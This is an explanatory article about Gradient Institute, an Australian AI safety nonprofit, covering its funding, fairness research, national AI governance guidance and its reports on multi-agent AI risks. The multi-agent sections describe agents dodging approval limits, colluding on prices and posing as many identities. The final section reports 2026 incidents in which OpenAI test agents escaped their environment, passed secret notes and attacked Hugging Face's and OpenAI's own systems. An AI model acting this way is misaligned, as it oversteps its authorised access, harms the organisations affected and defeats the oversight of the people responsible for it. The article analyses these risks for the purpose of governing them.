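# Gradient Institute: Australia's nonprofit for responsible and safe AI

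## Who founded Gradient Institute, who runs it and who pays for it

Gradient Institute is a small nonprofit that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and helps governments, companies and the public decide how to use and control it. It is a registered charity with its office at the University of Sydney in Australia. Bill Simpson-Young, one of its founders, has led it from the start. The institute began with the ethics of automated decisions and now works largely on AI safety, especially the risks that arise when AI agents interact. An AI agent is a system, built on the kind of large language model behind chatbots, that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result.

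Gradient Institute's 2026 home page, *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape*, lists three kinds of work. The institute does research, some of it for sponsors. It advises organisations on particular uses of AI, which can include checking that a system is safe to run. It also teaches, through courses for staff and plain-English guides for everyone else.

### The founding

Three organisations announced the institute on 13 December 2018: Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer; the University of Sydney; and Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. Their stated goal was a "world where all systems behave ethically" (CSIRO, 2018). The institute was to research the ethics of AI, build ethical AI systems, and turn its findings into open-source tools for business and government. Simpson-Young gave the example of recruitment. A system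 that learns from past hiring can be biased against groups that employers seldom hired, and the institute hoped to design recruitment systems that did not repeat this bias.

Two of the founders also supplied the institute's leaders. Simpson-Young came from Data61 to be chief executive, and Tiberio Caetano, who was and still is chief scientist, came from Ambiata, a company wholly owned by IAG. Julie Batch, chief customer officer of IAG, the lead partner, said the insurer hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's tools. IAG had an obvious use for them, as it was using AI to calculate customers' premiums, according to iTnews's *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*. Batch also called the institute's independence "critical". Duncan Ivison, the University of Sydney's deputy vice-chancellor, went a little further in the university's *Gradient Institute to create ethically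 aware artificial intelligence* (2018), saying the partners needed to "critique each other".

The institute gives 2019 as its founding year because its legal entity was formed shortly after the announcement. It registered as a charity on 19 February 2019, according to *Gradient Institute Ltd*, a profile that the private website CivicGraph compiled from public registers.

Data61 is no longer a member. The institute now lists two "foundation members", IAG and the University of Sydney, and names Data61 only in a long list of organisations that trust it. Data61 once helped fund the institute. MINT's *Gradient Institute*, an undated page by a research group that works with the institute, describes all three founders as joint funders. The institute gives no date or reason for the change on its current pages. The two still work together. Data61 staff reviewed drafts of the institute's 2025 report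 on AI agents, and that year the two organisations helped develop ways to measure what AI models can do in cybersecurity.

### People and purpose

Simpson-Young started out as a software engineer and research assistant on C4.5, one of the first machine-learning programs in commercial use, and later led research and development at Canon, Unisys and the government-funded laboratory NICTA, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young*. At Data61 he ran a team of 100 data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers.

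The team he runs now is a tenth of that size. Gradient Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* lists ten staff. Apart from the chief executive and an operations manager, all of them work in AI research, engineering, governance, advisory practice or teaching. The *Our Team* page lists about twenty other people, including the philosophers Seth Lazar and Huw Price, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall and the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Their expertise helps to explain how an institute with so few employees can take part in insurance research, international standards and model testing at the same time.

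The institute's stated purpose has shifted considerably, from AI systems towards people. In 2018, the aim was for researchers to build ethics into AI systems. By November 2023, the institute described its job as building "safety, ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems", with safety now listed first. In its *2025 Impact Report*, it says it wants Australians to "understand, steer and respond to AI", and on its 2026 home page it refers to "calibrated trust", meaning trust in proportion to the evidence.

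The institute tends to describe this newer purpose as its original one. It wrote in the impact report that it was formed so that decisions about AI would rest on the clearest possible understanding of what is at stake. The founders did mention public awareness and training in their announcement, but they put ethical systems and tools first. The older language is still on the team page, where the staff hope to make ethics "an integral part of data science and machine learning systems".

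Behind the current purpose stands what charities call a theory of change, an account of how their activities are supposed to produce the result they want. The institute's version runs as follows:

1. AI systems can do more than the people making decisions about them understand, and the gap is widening. Competition, political pressure and poor incentives push those people to decide quickly.
2. The institute narrows the gap. It does its own research, explains other people's, teaches, and takes part in public debate.
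3. It also argues for rules and structures that require or reward decision-makers for consulting the science, through advisory work and submissions to government.
4. Better-informed people, working inside better structures, then make decisions that do more good than harm.

Better understanding may not lead to better decisions. An executive who fully understands a risk may still release a product early because a competitor is about to. The institute seems to recognise this, since it blames incentives in the first step and proposes to change them in the third. But the third step is advocacy, which is slightly at odds with Simpson-Young's letter in the same report, where he places the institute "at a deliberate distance from lobbying". Presumably he means lobbying for commercial interests, since the institute does press governments for particular policies.

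### Where the money comes from

Australian charities report their finances each year to their regulator, the Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC). The figures below come from CivicGraph's *Accountability Brief* (2026), which reproduces the institute's figures up to 2023. CivicGraph generates these briefs automatically and advises readers to check important claims against the original records. All sums here are in Australian dollars.

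| Year | Income | Expenses | Surplus | Income from government | Full-time-equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.5m | $2.0m | $519,000 | $447,000 | 8 |
| 2021 | $2.2m | $1.9m | $333,000 | $411,000 | 7 |
| 2022 | $2.4m | $2.0m | $342,000 | $269,000 | 9 |
| 2023 | $2.0m | $2.0m | −$10,072 | $230,000 | 7 |

Spending hardly changed over these four years. The early surpluses raised total assets from $727,000 to $1.6 million, enough to cover nearly ten months of costs before subtracting any debts. Government supplied just under a fifth of income in 2020 and 2021, and about 11 per cent in the next two years. Donations were only $15,000 in 2023, according to CivicGraph's profile of the institute, so about $1.75 million of that year's income came from neither government nor donors. That money probably came from membership contributions, company training, advisory fees and private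 grants, but the reproduced figures don't show how much each contributed.

Federal funding has grown since then, and most of it comes from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), which leads on AI policy for the Australian government. The National AI Centre (NAIC), which is part of DISR, helps Australian businesses adopt AI. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 with $30 million over four years, studies and tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

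An online supplier profile, *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, puts the institute's federal contracts since 2020 at about $1.7 million. DISR accounts for a little over half, followed by the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, with $484,000, and the Department of Defence, which mostly bought training, with $194,000. The yearly value of new contracts rose from $220,000 in 2023 to $710,000 in 2025. These totals are rough, because the profile's count of contracts varies between 19 and 21, and one DISR training contract worth $163,000 seems to be counted twice, since CivicGraph lists two entries with the same number, date and value. Without the repeat, the 2025 figure would be nearer $550,000. Even that is more than a quarter of the institute's 2023 income, so the institute probably depends more on government now than the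 ACNC figures suggest.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR)'s *Consultancy Services Over $10,000* (2025), a list released under freedom-of-information law, records a payment of $110,000 to Gradient Institute for "safety or risk analysis" between 10 March and 20 June 2025. The dates and description fit the institute's 2025 report on AI agents, which DISR funded. A $270,000 contract followed in February 2026 for research on agents that interact across organisations. DISR also paid $75,000 that year to sponsor the AI Safety Forum, a conference at the University of Sydney.

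The institute names several other backers in its impact report but gives no amount for any of them. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave a grant for a programme to help not-for-profits use AI responsibly, and is paying for a public AI literacy initiative that began in January 2026. The institute is also a partner on two Linkage grants from the Australian Research Council, which are for applying academic research to practical problems. One funds research with the Australian National University (ANU), the University of Sydney and IAG on how insurance can be socially responsible in the age of AI. The other funds research with RMIT University and others on how policy can keep up with the technology. Being a partner on a grant does not necessarily mean that the institute receives much of the money. With ANU, it also helps to train young AI safety researchers, which the government's Next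 Generation Graduates Program partly funds.

In November 2023 Cadent, an ethical technology studio, donated money to Gradient Institute to fund a doctoral student for three months, as Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023) reported. The student was to study the use of language models to manipulate people for commercial, political or criminal ends, and look for technical defences. Neither party disclosed the sum.

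### The claim to independence

Gradient Institute calls itself independent, noting that it has no shareholders and sells no AI products. It says "we answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests", and gives this as the reason people trust it to be frank.

Nobody takes a profit from the institute, and it has no product of its own whose sales an unwelcome finding could hurt. But with seven or ten staff, it must raise about $2 million a year, and those who provide the money have interests in the subject.

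IAG is the closest of them to the institute. It uses AI in its business, helped to found the institute and remains one of two foundation members. Batch, who spoke for IAG at the launch, is now a non-executive member of the institute's board, and the team page lists an IAG analytics director. IAG staff were also among the reviewers of the 2025 report on agents. Some of this involvement is reasonable, since people who run AI systems in a large company know things about them that outsiders do not. It would be harder to defend if the institute were judging insurers' use of AI, and its Linkage project with IAG is close to that subject.

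Google's position is different because it develops AI. The literacy initiative that Google.org funds is meant to ground public debate "in evidence rather than myths", and an AI developer has a large stake in which fears about AI count as myths. The choice of content therefore matters more here than it would in a course on spreadsheet skills.

DISR both pays the institute and receives its advice. The institute had been urging the government since July 2023 to create an AI safety institute. The $270,000 contract began three months after the government agreed, and DISR published the resulting study as the new body's first publication, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). Few Australian organisations had worked on the problem, so DISR's choice of supplier is understandable. Still, an organisation that hopes for the next commission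 has a reason to soften its criticism of the client. Open competition would reduce this concern somewhat, but the supplier profile lists 14 of the institute's 21 federal contracts as limited tenders, in which an agency approaches suppliers of its choice.

In 2026 Gradient Institute became a delivery partner in a scheme that prepares Australian AI start-ups to sell to banks, insurers and pension funds. The National AI Centre is the principal sponsor and the four largest banks are among the founding partners, according to the institute's *Gradient partnering in the Buy Australian AI Partnership*. The institute contributes expertise in safe and responsible AI, and this role gives it some interest in the start-ups' success.

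These ties show where a funder could change a finding, but not that any funder has. Having many funders gives some protection if none is too large to lose, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case because the sources of $1.75 million of the 2023 income are not named. Yearly amounts for each major funder would settle this. It would also help to know what foundation members pay and whether they may appoint directors, whether sponsors can delay or alter a report before publication, and when board members with an outside interest recuse themselves. When the institute makes a submission to a government department, it could state which contracts it holds with that department. Anyone can already look up what DISR paid for the institute's risk analysis in 2025, but the institute would have to publish the figures for IAG and Google.org itself or persuade them to do so.

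## How it helps organisations check and govern their AI

Gradient Institute's early researchers mostly worked on technical ways to detect and correct automated decisions that treat groups of people unfairly. The institute now focuses more on governance, which means deciding who in an organisation is accountable for its AI systems and what checks those systems must pass.

### Measuring unfairness

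Unfairness is relatively easy to measure when a system gives yes-or-no answers. A bank can count how many men and women it approved for loans, and how many of each repaid. Unfairness is harder to measure when the system produces a number, such as an insurance premium, because few customers have exactly the same one. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, who all worked at the institute, proposed a way to measure it in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020).

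They started from three standard criteria. Let A be the group a person belongs to, Y the true outcome and S the system's prediction. For an insurer, Y might be the amount a customer claims in a year and S the amount the system predicted. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given".

- Independence, S ⊥ A: men and women receive the same spread of predictions.
- Separation, S ⊥ A | Y: among customers who claim the same amount, men and women received the same spread of predictions.
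- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S: among customers with the same prediction, men and women go on to claim the same spread of amounts.

To check independence, an analyst could compare how common each prediction is among women (A = 1) and men (A = 0). If the system is fair in this sense, the ratio is always 1. Estimating the two spreads separately is difficult, so Steinberg and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to turn the question round:

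P(S | A=1) / P(S | A=0) = [P(A=1 | S) / P(A=0 | S)] × [P(A=0) / P(A=1)]

Calculating the right-hand side requires only the share of women among all customers and the probability that a customer with a given prediction is a woman. A classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts cases into groups, can learn that probability from the data. Suppose half the customers are women, and the classifier gives a 75 per cent chance that a customer with a predicted cost of $900 is a woman. The ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so this prediction is three times as common among women as among men. The average over all customers gives one figure for the whole system.

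To test for separation, the analyst compares two classifiers that infer a customer's sex, one from the actual claims and the other from both the claims and the prediction. If the second does better, the prediction contains information about sex that the claims do not explain. To test for sufficiency, the analyst compares the classifier that uses both with one that uses only the prediction.

The researchers also built a version from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They scaled it so that 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible, and found it more reliable than the average ratio, which a single extreme case can dominate. In one simulation of 1,000 people, both groups received the same spread of predictions although their real outcomes differed. Unfairness was about 0 by independence, but 0.84 by separation and 0.90 by sufficiency, so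 a company that reported only independence would appear fair.

A month later the institute's researchers used the measures in training. In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) added a penalty for unfairness to the prediction error that training minimises. A heavier penalty makes the model fairer but usually less accurate. Training a new classifier at every step would be slow, so they chose a type that a single direct calculation can train. They tested the method on crime figures from 1,994 American communities and the grades of 5,000 law students. It traded accuracy for fairness about as well as a leading rival method. Its running time grew in proportion to the amount of data, while the rival's grew with the square of that amount.

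The method depends on its classifier. If the classifier is too poor to tell the groups apart, the system being checked will look fair, as Steinberg and colleagues acknowledged. Later tests by other researchers suggest that this problem is serious. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) measured the fairness of 22 models on each of three datasets, changing only the classifier. Three similar classifiers produced nearly the same ranking of the models, but another type produced an almost unrelated one. For independence, its correlations with the ranking from the institute's original choice of classifier were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13, where 1 would mean full agreement. The tests used the ratio version of the method, but the mutual-information version relies on the same kind of classifier. An auditor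 should therefore try several classifiers before telling a company that its system is fair.

### Choosing what to change

A company that finds a gap between groups still has to work out what causes it. In *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with simulated customers. The paper is about algorithmic bias, which occurs when an automated system systematically treats groups of people differently in a way that is unfair or unlawful. The Australian Human Rights Commission published the paper, and the institute led the technical work.

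In the simulation, an electricity retailer uses AI to predict which applicants will be profitable, and offers its competitive contracts only to them. In the first scenario, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants have lower incomes on average, as they do in Australia, and people with lower incomes are less likely to be profitable customers. The data are accurate and the model reflects them correctly, but the retailer still offers Indigenous applicants a contract 25 per cent less often than other applicants. To correct this, the researchers lowered the predicted chance of profit that an Indigenous applicant needed to get an offer.

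| Indigenous applicants compared with others | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an offer | 25% less often | 2% less often |
| Receive an offer, among those who would be profitable | 4% less often | 5% more often |
| Prove profitable, among those who receive an offer | 8% less often | 23% less often |
| Accuracy of predictions for Indigenous applicants | 87% | 79% |
| Accuracy of predictions for other applicants | 91% | 91% |

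The first three rows are yes-or-no versions of independence, separation and sufficiency. The correction nearly closes the first gap but almost triples the third. Wrong predictions about Indigenous applicants rise from 13 to 21 in every 100. Many of the new mistakes are contracts for people who will struggle to pay. According to the paper, the retailer would probably have to cancel their debts and absorb the cost. The retailer can use statistics to measure this trade-off, but not to decide whether to accept it.

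Making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate. In the second scenario, the retailer trains its model on old records, from a time when women appeared less profitable than they are now. Many businesses would respond by deleting customers' sex from the data, but here that reduced the gap in offers only from 16 to 10 per cent, because the model could often infer sex from browsing history. Training on current records reduced the gap to 1 per cent and raised accuracy for women from 88 to 93 per cent.

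The paper lists five possible remedies: collect better data, hide sensitive details, use a more complex model, change the decision rule, or predict something else. Newer records solved the second problem but would not help with the first, where the inequality lies outside the company.

These figures follow from assumptions the researchers chose, so they are not evidence about real electricity companies. A real company would find the cause harder to identify. In the third scenario, call-centre staff had been less willing to give south-east Asian customers extra time to pay, so those customers' records showed more late payments. The gap in offers was 10 per cent, but the other two measures showed gaps of only 1 per cent, because both depend on comparing the predictions with those distorted records.

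### Governing every system

This kind of work suits a company with data scientists and a particular system to examine. Many businesses have neither. They buy their AI from others, sometimes inside payroll or customer-service software, and may not know how much they have. In 2023 the institute and the National AI Centre published *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, a collection of practices for applying the government's voluntary principles. In July 2025 the centre engaged the institute again to help write something simpler.

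The result was the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the government published on 21 October 2025. It has a short version, *Foundations*, for organisations that are starting out, and a longer one with detailed instructions. Gradient Institute says it developed the six practices, *Foundations* and the templates with the centre, though *Foundations* carries only the centre's name. The centre wrote the longer version, and Gradient Institute, Data61 and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney were involved.

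*Foundations* divides its advice into 13 steps for getting started and 17 for later. The starting steps are as follows.

| Practice | What an organisation does first |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Put a senior leader in charge of AI and write an AI policy |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Work out whom each system could affect and give them a way to complain |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Screen planned uses for those that need more attention |
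| 4. Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems and tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 5. Test and monitor | Ask suppliers for proof of testing, test before use, monitor afterwards and protect data |
| 6. Maintain human control | Give a person oversight and the means to stop or override the system |

The practices come with three templates. The policy template has sample wording for an organisation to adapt, and does not cover ordinary spreadsheet formulas or simple "if–then" automations. The screening tool helps an organisation decide how much oversight a planned use of AI needs. The register records each AI system, its owner and the business reason for it.

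Take a homewares shop with eight employees that wants AI to handle complaints and refunds automatically. The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* gives this as an example of a use that may need stricter controls. The owner answers seven questions about the plan, and a "yes" to any of them is a warning. There is no score. The tool does not replace a risk assessment, so the owner still has to think through what could go wrong. The owner might decide to let the system approve small refunds, leave larger ones to staff, and give customers a way to reach a person. The shop's entry in the register might then read:

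- System: refund assistant, part of the customer-service software
- Owner: customer service manager
- Business reason: answer routine complaints the same day
- Use: approves refunds up to $50; staff decide the rest
- Screening: needs extra attention; risk assessment completed in March

If the shop later uses the same software to write marketing emails, the owner should screen that use separately, because the risks are different.

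The screening depends on how well the owner understands the product. An owner who does not realise that the software can pay refunds without approval may answer "no" to every question, and nothing will prompt a closer look. *Foundations* is similarly weak on fairness. It tells organisations to consider whether a system could make unfair decisions but does not name a measure of fairness, so a small lender could follow all 13 starting steps and still miss the kind of bias that the institute's researchers simulated in 2020.

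### From ten guardrails to six practices

The guidance updates the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, which contained ten requirements called guardrails. The government had also proposed making guardrails compulsory for high-risk uses. The centre says it condensed the ten guardrails into six, removed redundant language, and widened the audience to include organisations that develop AI as well as those that use it.

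Most of the content remains. Complaints, data governance and consulting affected people each had their own guardrail, and are now steps within the practices. Record-keeping changed more. The 2024 standard called for records that third parties could use to assess an organisation's compliance. *Foundations* also calls for organisations to document everything, but so that they can audit and review their own governance. It suggests that they "consider" independent testing only for uses that need additional attention.

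There is a good case for the shorter text, since a shop owner is more likely to act on six practices than on ten. Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* makes a similar argument, saying that the text focuses on essential practices "rather than adding complexity". Organisations that want more can use the longer version, which the centre based on the 2024 standard.

The larger objection to both documents is that no organisation has to follow them. When the guidance came out, legal experts and academics were asking for certainty about the government's approach and protection from harm, according to the news report *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025). Voluntary guidance helps businesses that already want to behave well, but it does little to protect the customers of other businesses.

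### Where the templates came from and who uses them

Some of the centre's templates are based on ones that Gradient Institute wrote in a Google.org-funded programme for not-for-profits. The institute made those governance templates for anyone to use, and helped three not-for-profits try them before releasing them more widely. It also held eight webinars for more than 350 attendees from over 140 organisations and produced three online courses. Infoxchange, a not-for-profit technology organisation, has since based a course on the same work.

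Testing the templates with real users was sensible, and charities were a good choice because many have little money or technical help. But three organisations is a small trial for documents now meant for every business in Australia. The institute's impact report does not cover what they changed or whether the templates helped them catch a problem.

The government's main website for businesses uses the guidance as its official advice on AI, and the public vocational colleges known as TAFE teach it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says its own use of AI follows the six practices, which is to be expected because it published them. The institute also says its talks and training reached more than 4,500 people in 2025, and it counts over 27,000 "interactions" with guidance materials. It does not explain what an interaction is, so the figure may include people who opened a template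 and closed it again. Even a completed template does not make a system safer unless somebody acts on it.

In the online edition of its impact report, Gradient Institute says it has directly advised the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, since 2021, and that in 2025 the bank ranked second among the world's banks for responsible use of AI. The institute does not say who made the ranking. The bank also has many of its own staff working on AI, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much the institute contributed.

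Surveys of what organisations do are more useful. The law firm Maddocks reports that 78 per cent of respondents to the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey for the National AI Centre, agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29 per cent had put responsible practices in place. The survey came before the guidance, so it provides a baseline for judging the guidance but does not measure its effect.

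In the same index, 94 per cent of organisations said they had AI standards or guidelines, but only 21 per cent checked suppliers' claims about their AI models. These figures are reported in *The AI risk assessment template* by Nexacu, a training company that has adopted the centre's screening questions. The fifth practice is for buyers to ask suppliers for proof of testing, so a rise in that 21 per cent would be better evidence of success than the number of downloads.

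## How it analyses the risks of AI agents that interact

A business that follows this guidance tests each AI system before using it. This may not be enough for AI agents, because agents that each pass their tests can still fail when they work together. Gradient Institute studied this problem in two reports funded by DISR. The first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), starts from the claim that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". It covers multi-agent systems, in which two or more agents affect one another's actions, and assumes that one organisation controls all the agents.

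### Six ways a group of agents can fail

Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes, or specific mechanisms by which a system can fail, and illustrate each with an invented case.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and the others build on it. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent can analyse a market well and still misread a simple chart. Suppose a manufacturer's forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000. A second agent buys materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. A person would probably question a tenfold jump, but agents tend to accept what other agents pass them.

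Agents can also misunderstand each other when neither has made an obvious mistake. For example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is out of immediate danger. The agent writing public announcements takes this to mean the substation has been repaired, and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

Deficient theory of mind is a failure to work out what other agents know, want or are about to do. For example, a retailer's stock agent and pricing agent both learn that demand for old games consoles is about to surge. The stock agent orders heavily, assuming prices will hold, but the pricing agent more than triples the price, and nobody buys the consoles when they arrive.

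Agents have mixed motives when their targets conflict. For example, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to reduce the money tied up in them. When the second starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both may meet their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts. The agents cause this problem by doing their jobs well, whereas in most of the other cases agents fail because they are not good enough.

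The last two failure modes undermine the common safeguard of having several agents consider the same question. Conformity bias makes agents defer to one another. If one member of a panel of marketing agents argues confidently for social media, the rest may drop better ideas and agree. Monoculture collapse can happen even if the agents never communicate. Agents built on the same model share its blind spots, so five fraud-detection agents may all miss the same new scheme. The company may then take their agreement as proof that nothing is wrong.

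Some made-up figures show how much shared blind spots matter. Suppose three agents check a company's invoices, and each misses 10 per cent of the errors.

- If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same one 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time.
- If they are identical, all three miss it 10 per cent of the time.
- If they behave identically half the time and independently the other half, all three miss it (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 5.05 per cent of the time.

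In the third case, about 50 times as many errors get through as the company would expect if it assumed independence. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help, because the rate at which errors get through can never fall below 5 per cent.

Switching to different models helps less than one might hope. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

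### Measuring the risk

The 2025 method follows the early steps of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. An organisation identifies the failure modes that its system is most exposed to, then tries to measure how likely they are. The manufacturer with the misread chart could use five kinds of evidence:

- **Benchmarks:** test the forecasting agent on many styles of chart and number format.
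- **Simulation:** run all the agents together in a virtual company, many times, and see how their behaviour changes.
- **Red teaming:** deliberately insert the figure of 105,000 and measure how much money the other agents waste.
- **Observational data:** search the agents' messages and actions for signs that they are accepting implausible orders.
- **Baselines:** compare the results with those of a single agent or a human team.

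Simulation is the main tool before release, because some failures appear only after agents have interacted for several rounds. The company then moves to a sandbox, which imitates real conditions in isolation, then to a small pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes it to more possible harm, so it should investigate any conflict between new and earlier results before going further. A successful pilot can still be misleading, because the extra human supervision may hide problems that return when that supervision is reduced.

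The method centres on validity, which means whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure and justifies the decisions people base on it. Reid and colleagues stress this because scientists cannot yet reliably predict how a language model will behave in a new setting. An agent that is greedy in a simple negotiation game may not be greedy when negotiating over a company's real resources. Counting how often agents agree is a poor measure of coordination, since they may be agreeing on a mistake. Several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion are more convincing than one good score.

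Rare failures are especially hard to measure. A failure that happens in one run in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 runs, so the authors recommend trying to provoke failures. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. With a rate of 2 per cent and a factor of 3, the company would plan for 6 per cent. They advise choosing a larger factor when the simulation is less trustworthy but offer no way to calculate it, so the result is partly a guess.

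The method leaves each organisation to judge how severe a failure would be and how to treat the risk, because both depend on the organisation, how it uses the agents and what risks it is willing to take. An error in an order for paper clips matters less than the same error in an order for medicine. The paper includes some general advice, such as limiting what agents can do instead of trying to perfect their reasoning.

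### Who can apply the controls

The 2026 report, the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, goes further into treatment. For each failure mode, Reid and colleagues list possible controls and who is in a position to apply them. They sort uses of agents into three governance tiers, according to the minimum common governance that binds the interacting agents:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
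- **Federated governance:** several organisations run their own agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
- **Open environments:** no central authority governs the agents, and common rules exist only where participants adopt them voluntarily.

An insurance claim could pass through any of these tiers. Under singular governance, the insurer has one agent that sorts claims and another that assesses them. The insurer can make the first agent fill in fixed fields, such as the policy number, date and amount, so that a missing detail is obvious. It can also inspect and stop both agents.

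Under federated governance, a customer who has logged in and accepted the insurer's terms might send an AI agent to make the claim. The insurer cannot see inside that agent, but it can set conditions for using the service, including how the two sides will settle a dispute if their agents misunderstand each other.

In an open environment, anyone can submit a claim, and the insurer may not know whether a person or an agent wrote the documents. It has to treat every submission as a possible attack. The safest course is to give its own agent a narrow job, such as copying details from documents into a form, and no power to pay anyone.

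The insurer's own software could be much the same in all three cases. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but they also warn that customers may start using agents on a service designed for people. The insurer would then leave the first tier without deciding to, and perhaps without noticing. This may be the report's most useful warning for ordinary businesses, which are more likely to encounter other people's agents than to build their own network.

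*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a summary for the National AI Centre, turns the tiers into advice for such businesses. It recommends that they evaluate their own agents together, agree on safeguards with other organisations before their agents interact, and limit what an agent can access inside the company if it deals with strangers.

The table below shows how the controls for three failures divide between one organisation and others.

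| Failure | What one organisation can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Agents misunderstand each other | Require fixed fields in messages between its own agents | Partners agree on what words such as "authorised" mean, and a shared platform enforces the message format |
| Pricing agents collude | Monitor its own agents' messages and reasoning | Shared rules make monitoring compulsory, and the marketplace watches for matching price rises |
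| One agent poses as many to build a false reputation (a Sybil attack) | Limit its dealings with unknown agents | A public identity system links each agent to a verified person or organisation |

Collusion shows why it matters who applies a control. Pricing agents can learn that rivals will match any price cut, and settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Their owners profit from this and have little reason to look for it, so only the marketplace operator or a regulator is likely to want to stop it. The report cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but the owners' incentive is the same.

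The most important control against Sybil attacks does not exist yet. The technical standards for proving an agent's identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise this. On this point, the report is more useful to a government than to a company, which can do little except limit its exposure.

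### How new the reports are, and whether the method works

Hammond, Chan and colleagues published a taxonomy of multi-agent risks, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in February 2025, five months before the institute's first report. Both of the institute's reports have nonetheless been called a "world first". The earlier taxonomy divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors, including unequal information and destabilising dynamics. Reid and colleagues cite it in their discussion of mixed motives, and the institute's 2026 report covers many of the same problems.

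It is still fair to make the narrower claim that the 2025 report was an early practical guide to analysing these risks inside one organisation, and that the 2026 report adds a systematic way to match risks and controls with the people who can act, according to how much governance the agents share. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses similar wording in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the web page that introduces the 2026 report. The department calls the report a "world-first systematic technical framework" and concedes that none of the failure modes is entirely new, but it also uses the phrase "an entirely new set of risks" in a heading on the same page.

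It is harder to say whether the method works, because neither report includes a trial of it on a working system and no company appears to have published one. Both reports mainly bring together other people's research. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, cites Gradient Institute, which shows that specialists have noticed its work but not that the method would help a company catch more failures than ordinary tests would.

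Trials may be scarce partly because few of these systems exist. When the institute consulted businesses for the 2026 report, it found that few had deliberately connected their agents, except in software development. Companies also have little incentive to publicise their failures. Much of the analysis of open environments is therefore about what could happen.

One of the report's best real cases comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The case supports the institute's claim that false beliefs can spread between agents. It also shows the limits of one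 recommended control, using different models, because these agents already ran on models from different companies.

### What the OpenAI incidents imply

In 2025, Reid and colleagues focused on unreliable agents instead of deceptive ones. They argued that most risks to organisations at the time came from models that were not capable enough, though they advised readers to follow research on deception. This was reasonable advice then for a business automating its invoices, but events at OpenAI a year later showed that it left out a lot.

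In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI staff traced the attack back to 7 May, two months before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems in two incidents.

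These agents did not fail for lack of ability, and it is not clear that deception was the main problem. In its account of the July 19 incidents, OpenAI reported "little evidence" of attempts to thwart humans, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). The 2025 report mostly leaves out a third possibility, that agents skilfully pursue a goal by means nobody authorised, although its stock agent does this on a small scale when it splits orders to avoid the approval limit.

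Conformity bias may also help to spread an attack. At least one OpenAI agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The institute had written about the same tendency in agents that copy each other's errors.

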